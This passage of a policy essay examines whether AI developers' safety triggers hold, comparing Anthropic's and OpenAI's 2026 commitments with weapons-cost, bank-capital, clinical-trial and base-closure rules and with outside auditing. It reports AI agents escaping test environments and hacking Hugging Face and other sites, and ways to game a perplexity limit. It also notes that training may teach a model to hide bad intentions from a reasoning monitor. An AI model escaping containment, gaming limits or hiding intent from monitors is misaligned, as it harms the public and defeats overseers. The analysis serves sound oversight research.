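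These clauses have a sound purpose, since a company that accepts limits its competitors ignore may protect nobody. But a single careless developer can release all the others from their promises. OpenAI's condition that it must stay more protective than the rival limits the damage but doesn't set a minimum level of protection, because the rival's safeguards could be very weak.

Anthropic reversed its clause in 2026, so it now starts from lower commitments and promises to do more in certain circumstances. If it has a clear lead, it will delay development until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risks. It will also delay if necessary to match its competitors' safety, but only with strong evidence that every competitor with a comparable model can make such an argument. If there were four such competitors, each with an independent 70% chance of producing convincing evidence,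 all four would do so only 24% of the time. The employee who led the rewrite doesn't expect much from these promises, because Anthropic can't easily find out what safeguards its rivals have.

### The August 2026 Risk Report

The best evidence against capture at Anthropic is how much it has disclosed that it could have kept quiet. In its Risk Report of 14 August 2026, the company revealed that its filters against biological weapons requests had not covered the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. The gap lasted from May 2025, when the filters were introduced, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access, and most could hold open-ended conversations with the models.

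A software flag meant for internal use had switched off the filters and the logging, so no reviewer would have seen a dangerous request. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and Anthropic wrote that many of those vendors couldn't have screened out even a novice trying to make a weapon. The Next Web points out that the company had left the gap open while assessing its own risks for the February report.

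Anthropic then had one of its models check everything the contractors had typed. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high-risk, and 757 of them came from the company's own teams. Of the other 440, 378 came from exercises in which testers deliberately tried to get dangerous answers. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random sample of 30 from the exercises. They found a handful that might have had both harmless and harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised the real-world risk, but that it made other undiscovered gaps more likely.

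The company also corrected its February rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. It had rated the risk "very low but not negligible", but now said the rating should have been "low" because it had overlooked the contractor platforms. No policy threshold required this correction, and it made the previous report look careless.

Anthropic also raised its rating for catastrophic harm from misaligned models, from "very low" to "low". It had still rated this risk "very low" shortly before, when it assessed Claude Opus 5. The company cited recent incidents in which models had misbehaved during cybersecurity tests. It said its arguments probably still supported "very low", but that it had chosen the higher rating to reflect its uncertainty. Claude, which Anthropic had asked to review the draft, reported that senior people had argued on both sides. If commercial pressure decided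 such arguments, Anthropic would probably have kept the lower rating.

Raising this rating had little consequence, however, because neither "low" nor "very low" stops a launch under the 2026 policy. The labels are also vague, as Mowshowitz complains, with no strict boundary between them. For novel biological weapons, Anthropic gave each threat actor a 1–10% chance of making an attempt, each attempt a 1–10% chance of success, and a successful weapon a 5–20% chance of use within a decade. With ten such actors, multiplying the low figures gives a risk of 1 in 20,000 per decade, and multiplying the high ones gives 1 in 50. Those match the ends of the range the company cited. With a range this wide, a reviewer under pressure could settle on a figure near the low end without misreporting anything.

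The company can also disclose only what it notices. According to a letter from the office of US Representative Casar, security incidents that Anthropic's models caused during tests went undetected for about three months. The company began checking its test transcripts on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Mowshowitz reports that models had unintended internet access in about 141,000 test runs and broke into real websites in three incidents. Without OpenAI's announcement, the August rating might well have stayed at "very low".

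Anthropic also withheld some information. In its review, Claude called the section on misalignment candid and largely faithful, but found part of it "more reassuring than the full record supports". It argued that Anthropic could have published an abstract account of one important incident that the company had redacted completely. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them alongside the report, but didn't add the account. Outsiders have criticized the ratings too. For example, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* doubted the staff surveys behind one of the February ratings.

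It is harder to tell whether money and staff followed the findings. Two months after raising its misalignment rating, Anthropic retired the Roadmap's only dated alignment goal. That fits the view that findings don't affect resources, but the transfer of staff to alignment in November fits the view that they do.

### An honest repair

Defenders of the February 2026 rewrite argue that the old promises were unachievable. The research organisation RAND had described what it would take to protect models against the strongest state-backed attackers and concluded that such protection wasn't yet possible. The employee who led the rewrite thought keeping the promises would therefore have meant a long pause while competitors carried on.

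He helped develop the idea of scaling policies in 2023, and says that getting one careful company to stop by itself was never a core aim. He had hoped the policies would push companies to build safeguards and give regulators something to copy. He had also expected a model to cross a recognisable line, at which point a developer could sound the alarm and governments would respond. Instead, companies entered a long period in which they could no longer show that their models were safe and couldn't convince others that the models were dangerous. A company that paused then might look alarmist and help its rivals raise money.

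On this view, the old policy also damaged the risk assessments, because staff had to keep arguing that models were below a threshold or that safeguards met a standard. A Risk Report only has to describe the danger, so its writers can be more honest when the danger is high. The August report is some evidence that this works, since its two higher ratings embarrassed the company but caused no delay.

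Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but came to view it more favourably. In their view, Anthropic could have kept its promise and paused, or kept it and used the escape clause when the time came, which would have given it a reason to argue that its own models added little risk. They thought it was better to drop the promise and explain why. They also noted that Anthropic hadn't reduced any protections already in place.

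### Rules changed before they could bind

The critics argue that the promise had value even if Anthropic might have broken it. Williams and Freund say that the company would have faced scrutiny from the public, and perhaps from regulators, if it had released a model without the promised safeguards. A pause would have shown that it took the danger seriously. A Risk Report in which the company calls the risk unacceptable and then justifies going ahead won't have the same effect. Other developers may also copy the weaker promises without copying the reports.

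Many people had believed that the promise was binding, and some of them lost trust in Anthropic when it turned out not to be. The employee accepts that the company was responsible for that impression. This weakens the defence that the escape clause had made every promise conditional all along. A company that has benefited for more than two years from appearing bound by a promise can't fairly use a footnote to excuse itself when the promise becomes hard to keep.

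The rewrite also removed a requirement that was achievable. Under the lower research threshold, Anthropic only had to make a written case that it had dealt with the most pressing risks of misalignment, and it was already producing something close to that. It could have kept this requirement while dropping the pause. Instead, it chose a single, higher threshold, just when it was struggling to rule out that its models had reached the lower one. Its Risk Reports cover some of the same ground, but it no longer has to argue that it has reduced the risks to an acceptable level.

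Anthropic could also have waited and used the escape clause openly, which the employee doesn't think would obviously have been wrong. But he feared that staff would have had to work to two incompatible plans, and that other companies would have concluded from the clause's use that they could scrap such promises as soon as they became inconvenient. He preferred to make the change before the last moment, which he thought might come soon.

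The two sides largely agree on the timing. Anthropic changed the rules before they could bind, and the employee who led the change timed it that way deliberately. He began pushing for it in February 2025, a year before the company reported trouble ruling out the research threshold, so he wasn't reacting to that result, but he could already foresee that the rules would bind. The two sides mainly disagree about whether Anthropic would have made the same changes if the old rules had been achievable but expensive.

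### Evidence that would tell the two apart

Anthropic could help show whether a change to a threshold is only a clarification by publishing its verdicts under both the old and the new wording for a year afterward. JPMorgan's executives would have learned a lot from the same comparison when the bank replaced its risk model. If every model falls on the same side of the old and new biological thresholds, the May 2026 change was a clarification, as Anthropic described it. If some models cross only the old threshold, readers could judge whether the difference matters.

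Internal drafts would also help. The rewrite took a year, so there should be dated versions of each threshold that an investigator could compare with the dates of test results. If a threshold moved shortly after a model came close to it, that would support the critics. If it was settled months earlier, that would support the company. An investigator could also compare the experts' draft ratings with the ones executives approved. If the drafts were repeatedly higher, with no new evidence in between, pressure would be the most likely explanation.

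The November 2026 finding gives outsiders a way to test Anthropic's new promises. Having met the research threshold, the company is supposed to record and analyse all its critical AI development, and its Roadmap sets a deadline of 1 January 2027. If it meets that goal, or misses it and says so, that would suggest the promises are meaningful. If it instead narrows the goal near the deadline because it can't meet it, it will be repeating the pattern its critics describe, this time with a target it chose because it considered it achievable.

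The employee predicted in February 2026 that no leading AI company would slow down by much on its own because of a policy like this. OpenAI slowed its development of Astra that August, and Anthropic postponed a training run in November. Both delays were much shorter than the pause he had in mind, but they suggest that a unilateral delay is more plausible than the case for the rewrite assumed, at least if it lasts weeks rather than years.

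## When fixed triggers hold and when they are worked around

A fixed trigger is a condition, set in advance, that starts a stated consequence when met. People accept the consequence before they know whom it will hurt, which should leave them less to bargain over when the finding comes in. But someone still has to measure the condition, and someone can usually waive the consequence, so the bargaining may move to the measurement and the waiver. Governments and researchers have used such triggers for decades in weapons buying, banking, medical trials and military base closures, with very different results.

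### Weapons that run over budget

The US Congress passed the Nunn–McCurdy Act in 1982 to control the rising cost of major weapons. The law uses two measures of cost per unit. Schwartz and O'Connor (2016), in *The Nunn-McCurdy Act*, define the broader one as the total cost of development, procurement and construction divided by the number of units. The programme's managers track the figure, and the head of the armed service reports a breach to Congress. A rise of 15% over the current baseline, or 30% over the original one, is a significant breach and mainly leads to more reporting. A rise of 25% over the current baseline, or 50% over the original one, is a critical breach.

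Since 2009, the law has required a programme with a critical breach to end unless the Secretary of Defense certifies, among other things, that it is essential to national security, that no cheaper alternative would do the job and that the new cost estimate is reasonable. If the programme continues, the Pentagon must withdraw its earlier approval, restructure the programme and explain to Congress why the cost grew.

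Sentinel, the missile meant to replace the Minuteman III, went through this process in 2024. In January, the Air Force reported that the cost per missile had risen about 37%, from $118 million to $162 million. By July, the Pentagon had estimated that the whole programme would cost $141 billion, 81% more than its 2020 estimate, and certified it anyway. It also withdrew approval for the engineering phase and accepted a delay of several years. This may have been the right decision, since a country that wants to keep land-based nuclear missiles must eventually replace a design from 1970. But anyone negotiating over Sentinel's cost knew that termination was unlikely.

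Most programmes survive a breach. The same Congressional Research Service report counted 37 breaches from 2007 onwards, 24 of them critical. *Amend Nunn-McCurdy Act to Improve Defense Acquisition Oversight*, a fact sheet from the watchdog group POGO, says that only four programmes ended through the law and compares this with all 37 breaches. Comparing it with the 24 critical breaches is fairer, because the others never threatened a programme with termination. On that basis, about five in six still continued, although at least four of the 24 breaches came before the 2009 presumption. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Cost Overruns and The Nunn-McCurdy Act* gives a later Pentagon count of 24 breaches in all from 2014 to 2024.

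For years the Pentagon could also avoid a breach by updating the baseline. Suppose a helicopter's unit cost rises by 20%, from $100 million to $120 million, and the Pentagon makes that the new baseline. A second rise of 20% takes the cost to $144 million. Neither rise reaches 25%, but the helicopter now costs 44% more than planned. Congress closed this loophole in 2006 by adding the comparison with the original baseline. Under that rule, the same programme would have a significant breach at $144 million and a critical one at $150 million.

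The measure can also produce false alarms. If an aircraft costs $10 billion to develop and the Pentagon buys 100 at $100 million each, the unit cost is $200 million. If the Pentagon then decides to buy only 50, the unit cost rises to $300 million, a critical breach, even though nobody has overspent. In 2011, GAO reported that the Pentagon wanted lighter requirements for breaches of this kind. GAO suggested that the Pentagon could track research and development costs instead, since they don't depend on the quantity. The Pentagon's request was reasonable, but granting it would have given the Pentagon a reason to blame quantity whenever it could.

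Breaches often come too late to change much. GAO found that nearly 40% occurred after the decision to start production, when fewer options remain, and for 2012 to 2021 the share was over half. The law has worked better as a way to force a second look at programs than as a way to change them. The Joint Staff set up its own earlier warning to catch cost growth before it became a breach, which suggests that breaches have consequences officials want to avoid.

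### Banks that run short of capital

In the 1980s, American supervisors let many insolvent savings banks stay open, hoping they would recover, and the banks' losses grew. Congress responded in 1991 with a rule called prompt corrective action, under which a bank's capital ratios determine what supervisors must do. The bank calculates the ratios each quarter and examiners check them. A bank that falls below the minimum must limit its growth, stop most dividends and submit a plan to restore its capital, normally within 45 days. Once its tangible equity falls to 2% of its assets, the supervisor has 90 days to close it.

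The supervisor can choose another course only if it documents why that would be better and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) agrees. The waiver is well designed because the FDIC insures the deposits and pays when a delay makes the losses worse.

GAO found in 2007 that supervisors had generally taken the steps the rule required in the cases it sampled. But after the financial crisis, GAO reported that every bank that went through the process for lack of capital and then failed still cost the insurance fund money. As a share of assets, those losses were comparable to those from failed banks that hadn't gone through the process.

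But capital ratios lag behind events. Suppose a bank has $10 billion of assets and $600 million of equity, and will eventually lose $700 million on loans to struggling borrowers. The bank is already insolvent by $100 million. If it recognises $100 million of losses each quarter, though, its reported equity takes a year to fall to about 2% of assets, and the 90-day period starts only then. Silicon Valley Bank still counted as well capitalised at the end of 2022, ten weeks before it collapsed.

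Banks and friendly supervisors can also adjust the capital ratios that the triggers depend on. In May 2008, the parent company of IndyMac, a large mortgage lender in California, put $18 million into the bank. A senior official at its supervisor, the Office of Thrift Supervision, let IndyMac record the money as if it had arrived by the end of March. The earlier date kept the bank in the top capital category on paper, so it could keep taking deposits through brokers without asking the FDIC, and the official didn't have to waive the rule. IndyMac failed in July, costing the insurance fund more than $10 billion.

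### Trials that could stop early

Researchers running a large clinical trial check the results several times before the end, in case the drug proves so effective or so harmful that continuing would be wrong. Each check is another chance to mistake luck for a real effect. If a drug does nothing and researchers test for an effect five times at the usual 5% significance level, they have about a 14% chance of finding one at least once.

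Statisticians deal with this by demanding stronger evidence at the early looks. They measure the evidence with a z-score, the difference between the two groups divided by its standard error. Under the method that O'Brien and Fleming published in 1979, the boundary at look k of five is 2.04 × √(5/k), which keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at 5%:

| Look | Share of the data | z-score needed | Chance of a result this extreme if the drug does nothing |
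|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 4.56 | 1 in 200,000 |
| 2 | 40% | 3.23 | 1 in 800 |
| 3 | 60% | 2.63 | 1 in 120 |
| 4 | 80% | 2.28 | 1 in 44 |
| 5 | 100% | 2.04 | 1 in 24 |

A strict trigger can do harm even when it works as intended. Suppose a trial will enrol 2,000 patients and give half of them a drug. At the second look, 80 of the 400 patients without the drug have died, compared with 50 of the 400 on it. The z-score is 2.9, which would be convincing in a finished trial but is below the boundary of 3.23 for stopping at this look, so the trial goes on. If the death rates stay the same, the score reaches 3.5 at the third look and passes that look's boundary of 2.63. By then another 200 patients have gone without the drug, and about 15 of them have died who would have lived if they had taken it.

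An independent statistician usually does the calculation and shows it to a data monitoring committee, whose members are specialists from outside the drug company. The committee recommends whether to stop, and the trial's sponsor or steering committee makes the final decision. Most committees treat the boundary as a guideline and also consider side effects, missing data and whether the result would convince other doctors.

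No official count exists of how often trials stop at a boundary, but there are well-known cases of both stopping and continuing. In 2002, the Women's Health Initiative stopped its trial of combined hormone therapy about three years early, after breast cancers passed the boundary for harm and the overall risks appeared to outweigh the benefits. In the CHARM trials of a heart failure drug, an early difference in deaths was striking enough to raise the question of stopping, but the committee chose to continue, and the difference was borderline by the end. Stopping early would have led doctors to overestimate the drug's benefit.

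Committees can have this much discretion because their members gain little from either decision. The company has a stake, but it normally doesn't see the interim results, so it can't lobby over them. Few other reviews withhold this kind of information from the interested party.

### Bases that nobody wanted to lose

Closing a military base saves money for the whole country but hurts one district badly, so that district's representatives in Congress fight to keep it open. After Congress tightened the rules on closures in 1977, the Pentagon closed no major base for over a decade. The solution, first used in 1988, was to bundle closures into a single package.

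In the rounds that followed, the Pentagon drew up a list of bases to close, using published criteria and its forecast of the forces it would need. An independent commission then held hearings and could add or remove bases. The President had to accept or reject the commission's list as a whole. If he accepted it, the closures went ahead unless Congress passed a resolution within 45 days rejecting the whole list. Members couldn't propose amendments.

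Suppose a legislature has 100 districts and a list would close 30 bases. Each closure saves $100 million, or $1 million for every district, but costs its own district $40 million. If members could vote on each base separately, a member could earn a favour by saving a colleague's base, at a cost of only $1 million to their own district. The 30 affected members could trade favours until most of the list was gone. If members had to vote on the whole list at once, 70 districts would gain $30 million each from approving it. The other 30 would each lose $10 million, which is the $40 million cost minus their $30 million share of the savings, and their members would have no votes on individual bases to trade.

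The rule held in all five rounds of base closures, from 1988 to 2005. Opponents forced a vote on every list, in the Senate in 1993 and in the House in the other years, but never came close to winning. In 2005, the House defeated the resolution to reject the list by 324 votes to 85. The first four rounds closed nearly 100 major bases.

Politicians did find some ways around the process. In 1995, the commission voted to close two Air Force maintenance depots, in California and Texas, and President Clinton responded with a plan for private contractors to keep the work there. Many in Congress saw this as a favour to two states with many electoral votes, and Congress authorised no further round for years. Although Congress couldn't amend the commission's list, it could refuse to authorise new rounds, as it did again when the Pentagon asked for them in the 2010s.

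Voting on a package as a whole also means accepting its mistakes. The cost of carrying out the 2005 base-closure round rose from an estimated $21 billion to $35 billion, partly because the Pentagon used the round to reorganise and rebuild as well as to close bases. Members of Congress who objected to a particular project could block it only by rejecting the whole package.

### What stopped OpenAI's training in 2026

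OpenAI's Preparedness Framework contains a trigger that was tested in August 2026. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that the framework committed OpenAI to pausing development if a model reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, while it worked out further protections. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI's own staff judge whether a model has reached the level, and its leadership decides what follows.

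OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could no longer rule out the Critical level for Astra, based on tests from the previous few days and expert assessments. OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all uses of the model as an agent. To its credit, it didn't wait for proof that Astra had reached the threshold. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown as required by the framework and reported that OpenAI had told the White House about it.

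But in July, OpenAI's AI agents had already broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services. Astra wasn't involved. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for its latest models intended for release. OpenAI gave both the incident and the evidence about Astra as reasons for slowing down. According to Forlini, OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically".

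The dates suggest that the incident mattered more for the two-week pause than the Astra tests did. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, dates OpenAI's first halt to July, after the company had disclosed the attack. OpenAI tested Astra in early August, so those tests can't have started a pause that began in July. In its September post about Astra, OpenAI also wrote that the two-week pause came after the incident and was meant to harden its training systems. The start date remains uncertain because OpenAI hasn't published one, and the July date may instead refer to when it shut down certain work with code and internet access straight after the attack.

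OpenAI applied its strictest security rules to Astra because it might meet the threshold for a Critical rating, and on 18 August a significant number of Astra workloads had yet to meet those rules. The largest planned training run, for future versions of Astra, stayed on hold until 28 August while OpenAI raised its safety and security standards. Either the incident or the possible rating could explain that delay.

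OpenAI had some reason to emphasise the framework, since a planned slowdown sounds better than an emergency stop. It could also be right that both events showed its models had become more capable than its research systems were built to contain. If so, the threshold might have led to a similar pause a few weeks later even without the attack. Nobody can know, because the company never faced the threshold in a month without an attack.

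OpenAI had fixed the condition for stopping in advance but left the condition for restarting to judgement. On 1 September, 25 days after its first announcement, it decided that Astra did meet the Critical threshold and that the model's safeguards were good enough for release. It published some of the evidence, including tests of attempts to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, in which Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for an earlier model. But the August announcement had set no required refusal rate, so readers couldn't tell whether 91.5% was a pass or simply the figure OpenAI had when it was ready to launch.

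The second pause, in September, also followed incidents. OpenAI stopped training its latest models hours after disclosing that its agents had acted in unexpected ways on US government websites. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that an agent had also escaped from a secure test environment the weekend before, so the improvements made after the Hugging Face attack hadn't been enough. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. A visible failure can evidently stop training at an AI developer, at least for a while. It is less clear whether a test result alone could do so, and a trigger that requires an accident first isn't much use against the worst risks.

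### A limit based on predicting text

In November 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed a trigger that several developers could share. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes an essay in which Altman and Brockman called for agreed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. A shared limit would address Anthropic's objection to pausing alone.

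They suggested measuring progress by perplexity. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, had argued for this measure a week earlier. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of its training, and lower is better. If a model typically gives the correct next word fragment a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4. If it gives a probability of one in two, its perplexity is 2. Researchers often use the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which is 1.39 for the first model and 0.69 for the second.

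A number like this leaves less room for argument than a threshold based on whether a model could replace scarce experts. But Altman and Brockman's proposal isn't yet a complete trigger, because they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as a limit, including that it leaves out reinforcement learning. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, gives his comparison of older OpenAI models. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 on Anthropic's overall measure of ability, against 149 for o3, so a limit on loss would have stopped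 the weaker model first.

Kaplan's second objection is that a company could easily make its loss look worse without weakening the model. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model that never produced the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it would assign zero probability to words that appear in the test text.

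A less obvious version of this trick would also work. The company could take a model with a perplexity of 2 and train it to assign a one-in-a-billion probability to a common word fragment that makes up 1% of the text. The model's average loss would rise from 0.69 to about 0.89, and its perplexity to about 2.4. The company could then keep improving the model on the other 99% of the text until its overall perplexity was back to 2. Credit Suisse's business side used the "Bad Week" test in much the same way.

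Larsen and colleagues would have auditors read the training methods and data, and briefly retrain a model to reveal any ability the company had hidden. They admit that what counts as cheating may be unclear. A company might have good technical reasons to change how it splits text into fragments, or to train a model to predict several fragments at once, and either change could affect the score, so they want a third party to decide such cases. They still consider perplexity harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case, and on balance they favour the proposal.

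Kaplan also warned that companies limited in pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning, where he sees a greater risk of models learning to act against people's intentions. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic has evidence that faulty training environments contributed to some recent incidents. It is uncertain how much progress would continue despite the limit. Using publicly available models, Ivanov estimated in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that abilities at a given perplexity have grown about half as fast as the abilities of the best of those models (likely range 35% to 75%). If that held for the leading companies, progress that would otherwise take two years would take a little under four. But they would presumably work harder on methods the limit didn't cover, so the delay could be shorter.

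The temptation to break a limit also grows with time. Developers would keep finding better training methods that the limit stopped them from using fully. If methods improved threefold each year, a company that broke the agreement after one year could use a threefold gain at once, and after two years a ninefold gain. Larsen and colleagues would therefore like to restrict research into new pretraining methods as well, a restriction that would be much harder to check than a score.

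### What the durable triggers had in common

Base closures have the best record of the older triggers and Nunn–McCurdy has the worst. The differences between them point to three conditions:

| Trigger | Can those it restrains change the measure? | Is the consequence achievable? | What does a waiver take? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons costs | Partly, and more easily before 2006 | Often not, if nothing else can do the job | A certification by the Secretary of Defense |
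| Bank capital | Partly, by recognising losses late | Yes, the FDIC closes banks routinely | The agreement of the FDIC, which bears the losses |
| Trial boundaries | Rarely, since the sponsor can't see the results | Yes | The judgement of outsiders with little to gain |
| Base closures | No, members of Congress can't amend the list | Yes, spread over several years | A public vote by both houses to reject every closure |

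For a fixed trigger to hold, the people it restrains must not control the measure. IndyMac passed its test by changing a date, and the Pentagon used to avoid breaches by updating a baseline. Independent measurement isn't enough if the measured quantity changes too late, as happened in the bank failures after 2008.

A fixed trigger holds only if the organisation can carry out the consequence. Closing a military base is painful, but the country can manage without it. By contrast, few officials were ever going to cancel Sentinel with no replacement for the old missiles, so the threat of cancellation did little to restrain its costs. Anthropic's old commitment to pause, possibly for years, had the same weakness.

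Finally, for a trigger to hold, a waiver has to be public and difficult for the people who want it. The Secretary's certification of a weapon is public but easy, since it needs nobody else's consent and the money comes largely from later budgets. Rejecting a base closure list required a majority of both houses to vote openly for keeping every unnecessary base, and the President could have vetoed the result. Trial committees' triggers hold even though they are much easier to waive, which suggests that difficulty matters less when the people who can grant a waiver have no stake.

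Four cases can't prove that all these conditions are necessary, and OpenAI's Astra decision is a partial counterexample. The company ran the tests itself and still declared that its model had crossed the threshold. But the required response was achievable, with a few weeks of delay and some expensive security work. Ignoring the threshold would also have been unusually embarrassing a few weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. A developer facing a longer pause, with no such recent attack, would have had more reason to conclude that its model fell just short of the threshold.

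A perplexity limit could meet the conditions if its designers specified what the November proposal left out. Someone other than the developers would have to choose the test text, keep it secret and rule on changes in training methods. Crossing the limit could delay the company's next large training run until its monitoring passed a test with a stated pass mark. An exception might require the public consent of the other signatories, who would suffer some of the harm if it went wrong. But they would also be the company's competitors, and might refuse a reasonable request just to keep the company behind them.

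## When outside reviewers correct a review

An organisation can answer doubts about its own review by asking outsiders to check it. But if it chooses and pays those outsiders, they have some of the same reasons to be lenient as its own staff. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from pollution auditors in western India.

### Auditors who no longer worked for the polluter

Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required factories that could pollute heavily to submit a yearly environmental audit. The factory hires and pays an auditing firm, which visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the state regulator. The rules barred firms from auditing the same factory more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its licence. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a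 proper one at a textile plant, the most common type, cost around 40,000. Some auditors evidently reported measurements they hadn't taken.

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator to test a different system. For two years, a randomly chosen half of 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat came under new rules, while the rest stayed under the old ones.

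The researchers assigned each factory in the first group an auditor at random, so it couldn't choose a lenient one. They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges then made unannounced visits, called back-checks, to repeat a random 20% of the measurements. From the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

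Only one reading in five was checked, but most firms audited several factories, which raised the chance that at least one of a firm's false readings would be checked. A firm that filed false readings for eight factories, each with a 20% chance of a back-check, would have only a 17% chance of escaping every check (0.8⁸).

Under the old rules, 29% of readings falsely showed a factory within the legal limit. Many of these were just below it, but the true figures could be far higher. For one measure of water pollution with a limit of 30 milligrams per litre, the back-checks found an average of 191 at factories whose wastewater got no further treatment. The new rules cut the share of false readings by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules in the same year and reported more pollution at the factories under the new rules, so the improvement didn't come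 simply from recruiting more honest auditors.

Pollution fell too, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for those far over the limit. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The average also depends on extremely high readings from a few factories under the old rules. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings, the estimated reduction shrank to 0.11 standard deviations, at the edge of statistical significance. They had good reasons to think the high readings were real, but the evidence that auditors became more honest is stronger than the evidence that factories polluted less.

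Every factory in the first group got all the changes, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution at these factories jumped at the start of the second year, just as accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay had an effect of its own. But this is a comparison over time, and something else may have changed that January.

Duflo and colleagues also argue that the parts depend on one another. If factories could still choose their auditors, auditors known for leniency would attract work even with back-checks. If nobody repeated the measurements, an auditor could take both the higher fee and a bribe. An organisation that copied only one part, such as paying its reviewers from a neutral fund, therefore couldn't count on an improvement close to 80%.

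The reform also relied on two things that many risk reviews lack. First, engineers could go back ten days later and measure the same pollutant at the same pipe. Nobody can check an estimate of the chance of a catastrophe that way. Second, the audits went to a regulator that could have a factory's electricity cut off. Honest audits might have changed nothing if the regulator had no power to act on them.

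### Outside panels on American defence

Reviewers who are independent of the organisation they review can still depend on someone else. The US Congress set up outside panels alongside the Pentagon's defence reviews of 1997, 2010 and 2014. The panels didn't have to fit their advice to a budget, the main constraint on the Pentagon's own drafters, but Cohen found that they tended to be more hawkish and less analytical than the Pentagon.

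The armed services committees of the House and Senate chose the ten members of the 2014 panel. The panel recommended an active Army of 490,000 soldiers, at least 40,000 more than the Pentagon expected to keep under the budget caps. It didn't have the resources to repeat the Pentagon's modelling. For the Navy, it used Robert Gates's last budget as defence secretary and the force levels of the 1993 review as rough guides, and arrived at between 323 and 346 ships. Participants later admitted that the panel's numbers were "fairly superficial". The members agreed that the Air Force should be larger but couldn't agree on a size.

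Chuck Hagel, the defence secretary, had also asked the panel whether the Pentagon was buying the right weapons. He worried that an internal review couldn't look critically at the services' favourite programmes. An outside panel seemed ideal because its members didn't have to keep working with the services afterwards. But the panel offered only general directions, such as more submarines and long-range strike aircraft, and no detailed list of programmes to expand or cut.

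Cohen attributes the hawkishness to the choice of members and the absence of a budget limit, and the thin analysis to small staffs who mostly worked part-time. A panel without a budget limit can describe dangers that the Pentagon would prefer to leave out. It can also recommend more of everything and so avoid the hard choices that the services' bargaining had blocked inside the Pentagon. That suited members of Congress who wanted to spend more on defence.

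Three panels are a small sample, and a hawkish recommendation isn't necessarily wrong. Russia had seized Crimea a few months before the 2014 panel reported. Philip Odeen's 1997 warning about percentage cuts showed that outsiders could recognise the bargaining, but they didn't have the staff or the incentive to produce a better plan.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR published reviews of three Anthropic risk assessments between October 2025 and May 2026. Anthropic chose METR but didn't pay it. METR gets most of its funding from donations, takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. However, it uses significant free access to the companies' models, and it couldn't do these reviews without their cooperation. METR also helped develop the idea of tying safeguards to measured capabilities, so it may want scaling policies to succeed.

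Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should be paid fairly. The Gujarat experiment gives that view some support. Auditors there became more honest while earning almost twice the old fee, but the money came from a fund the factories didn't control.

| | October 2025 | March 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Automated research by Opus 4.6 and weaker models |
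| Time from start to final draft | About 10 weeks | 3 weeks | About 7 weeks |
| METR's view of Anthropic's conclusion | Agreed | Agreed | Agreed, but on other evidence |
| Change in METR's objections after revisions | From 6 significant and 17 minor to 3 and 9 | 2 significant and 6 minor fewer | 1 significant and 1 minor fewer |
| Anthropic's say over publication | Check for confidential information | Check, plus a right of veto | Check, plus a right of veto |

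The clearest factual correction came from the first review. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR read the unredacted report and a draft of Anthropic's internal critique of it, and asked the company to confirm a list of assumptions. One was that training hadn't discouraged the model from writing down bad intentions in its reasoning. This matters because Anthropic monitors that reasoning for warning signs, and a model penalized for writing down bad intentions may learn to leave them out without behaving any better.

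Anthropic first replied that the amount of such training pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, the company investigated further, found that the amount might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The specific outside question was useful even without any suspicion that Anthropic was lying, because it made the company check something it had believed.

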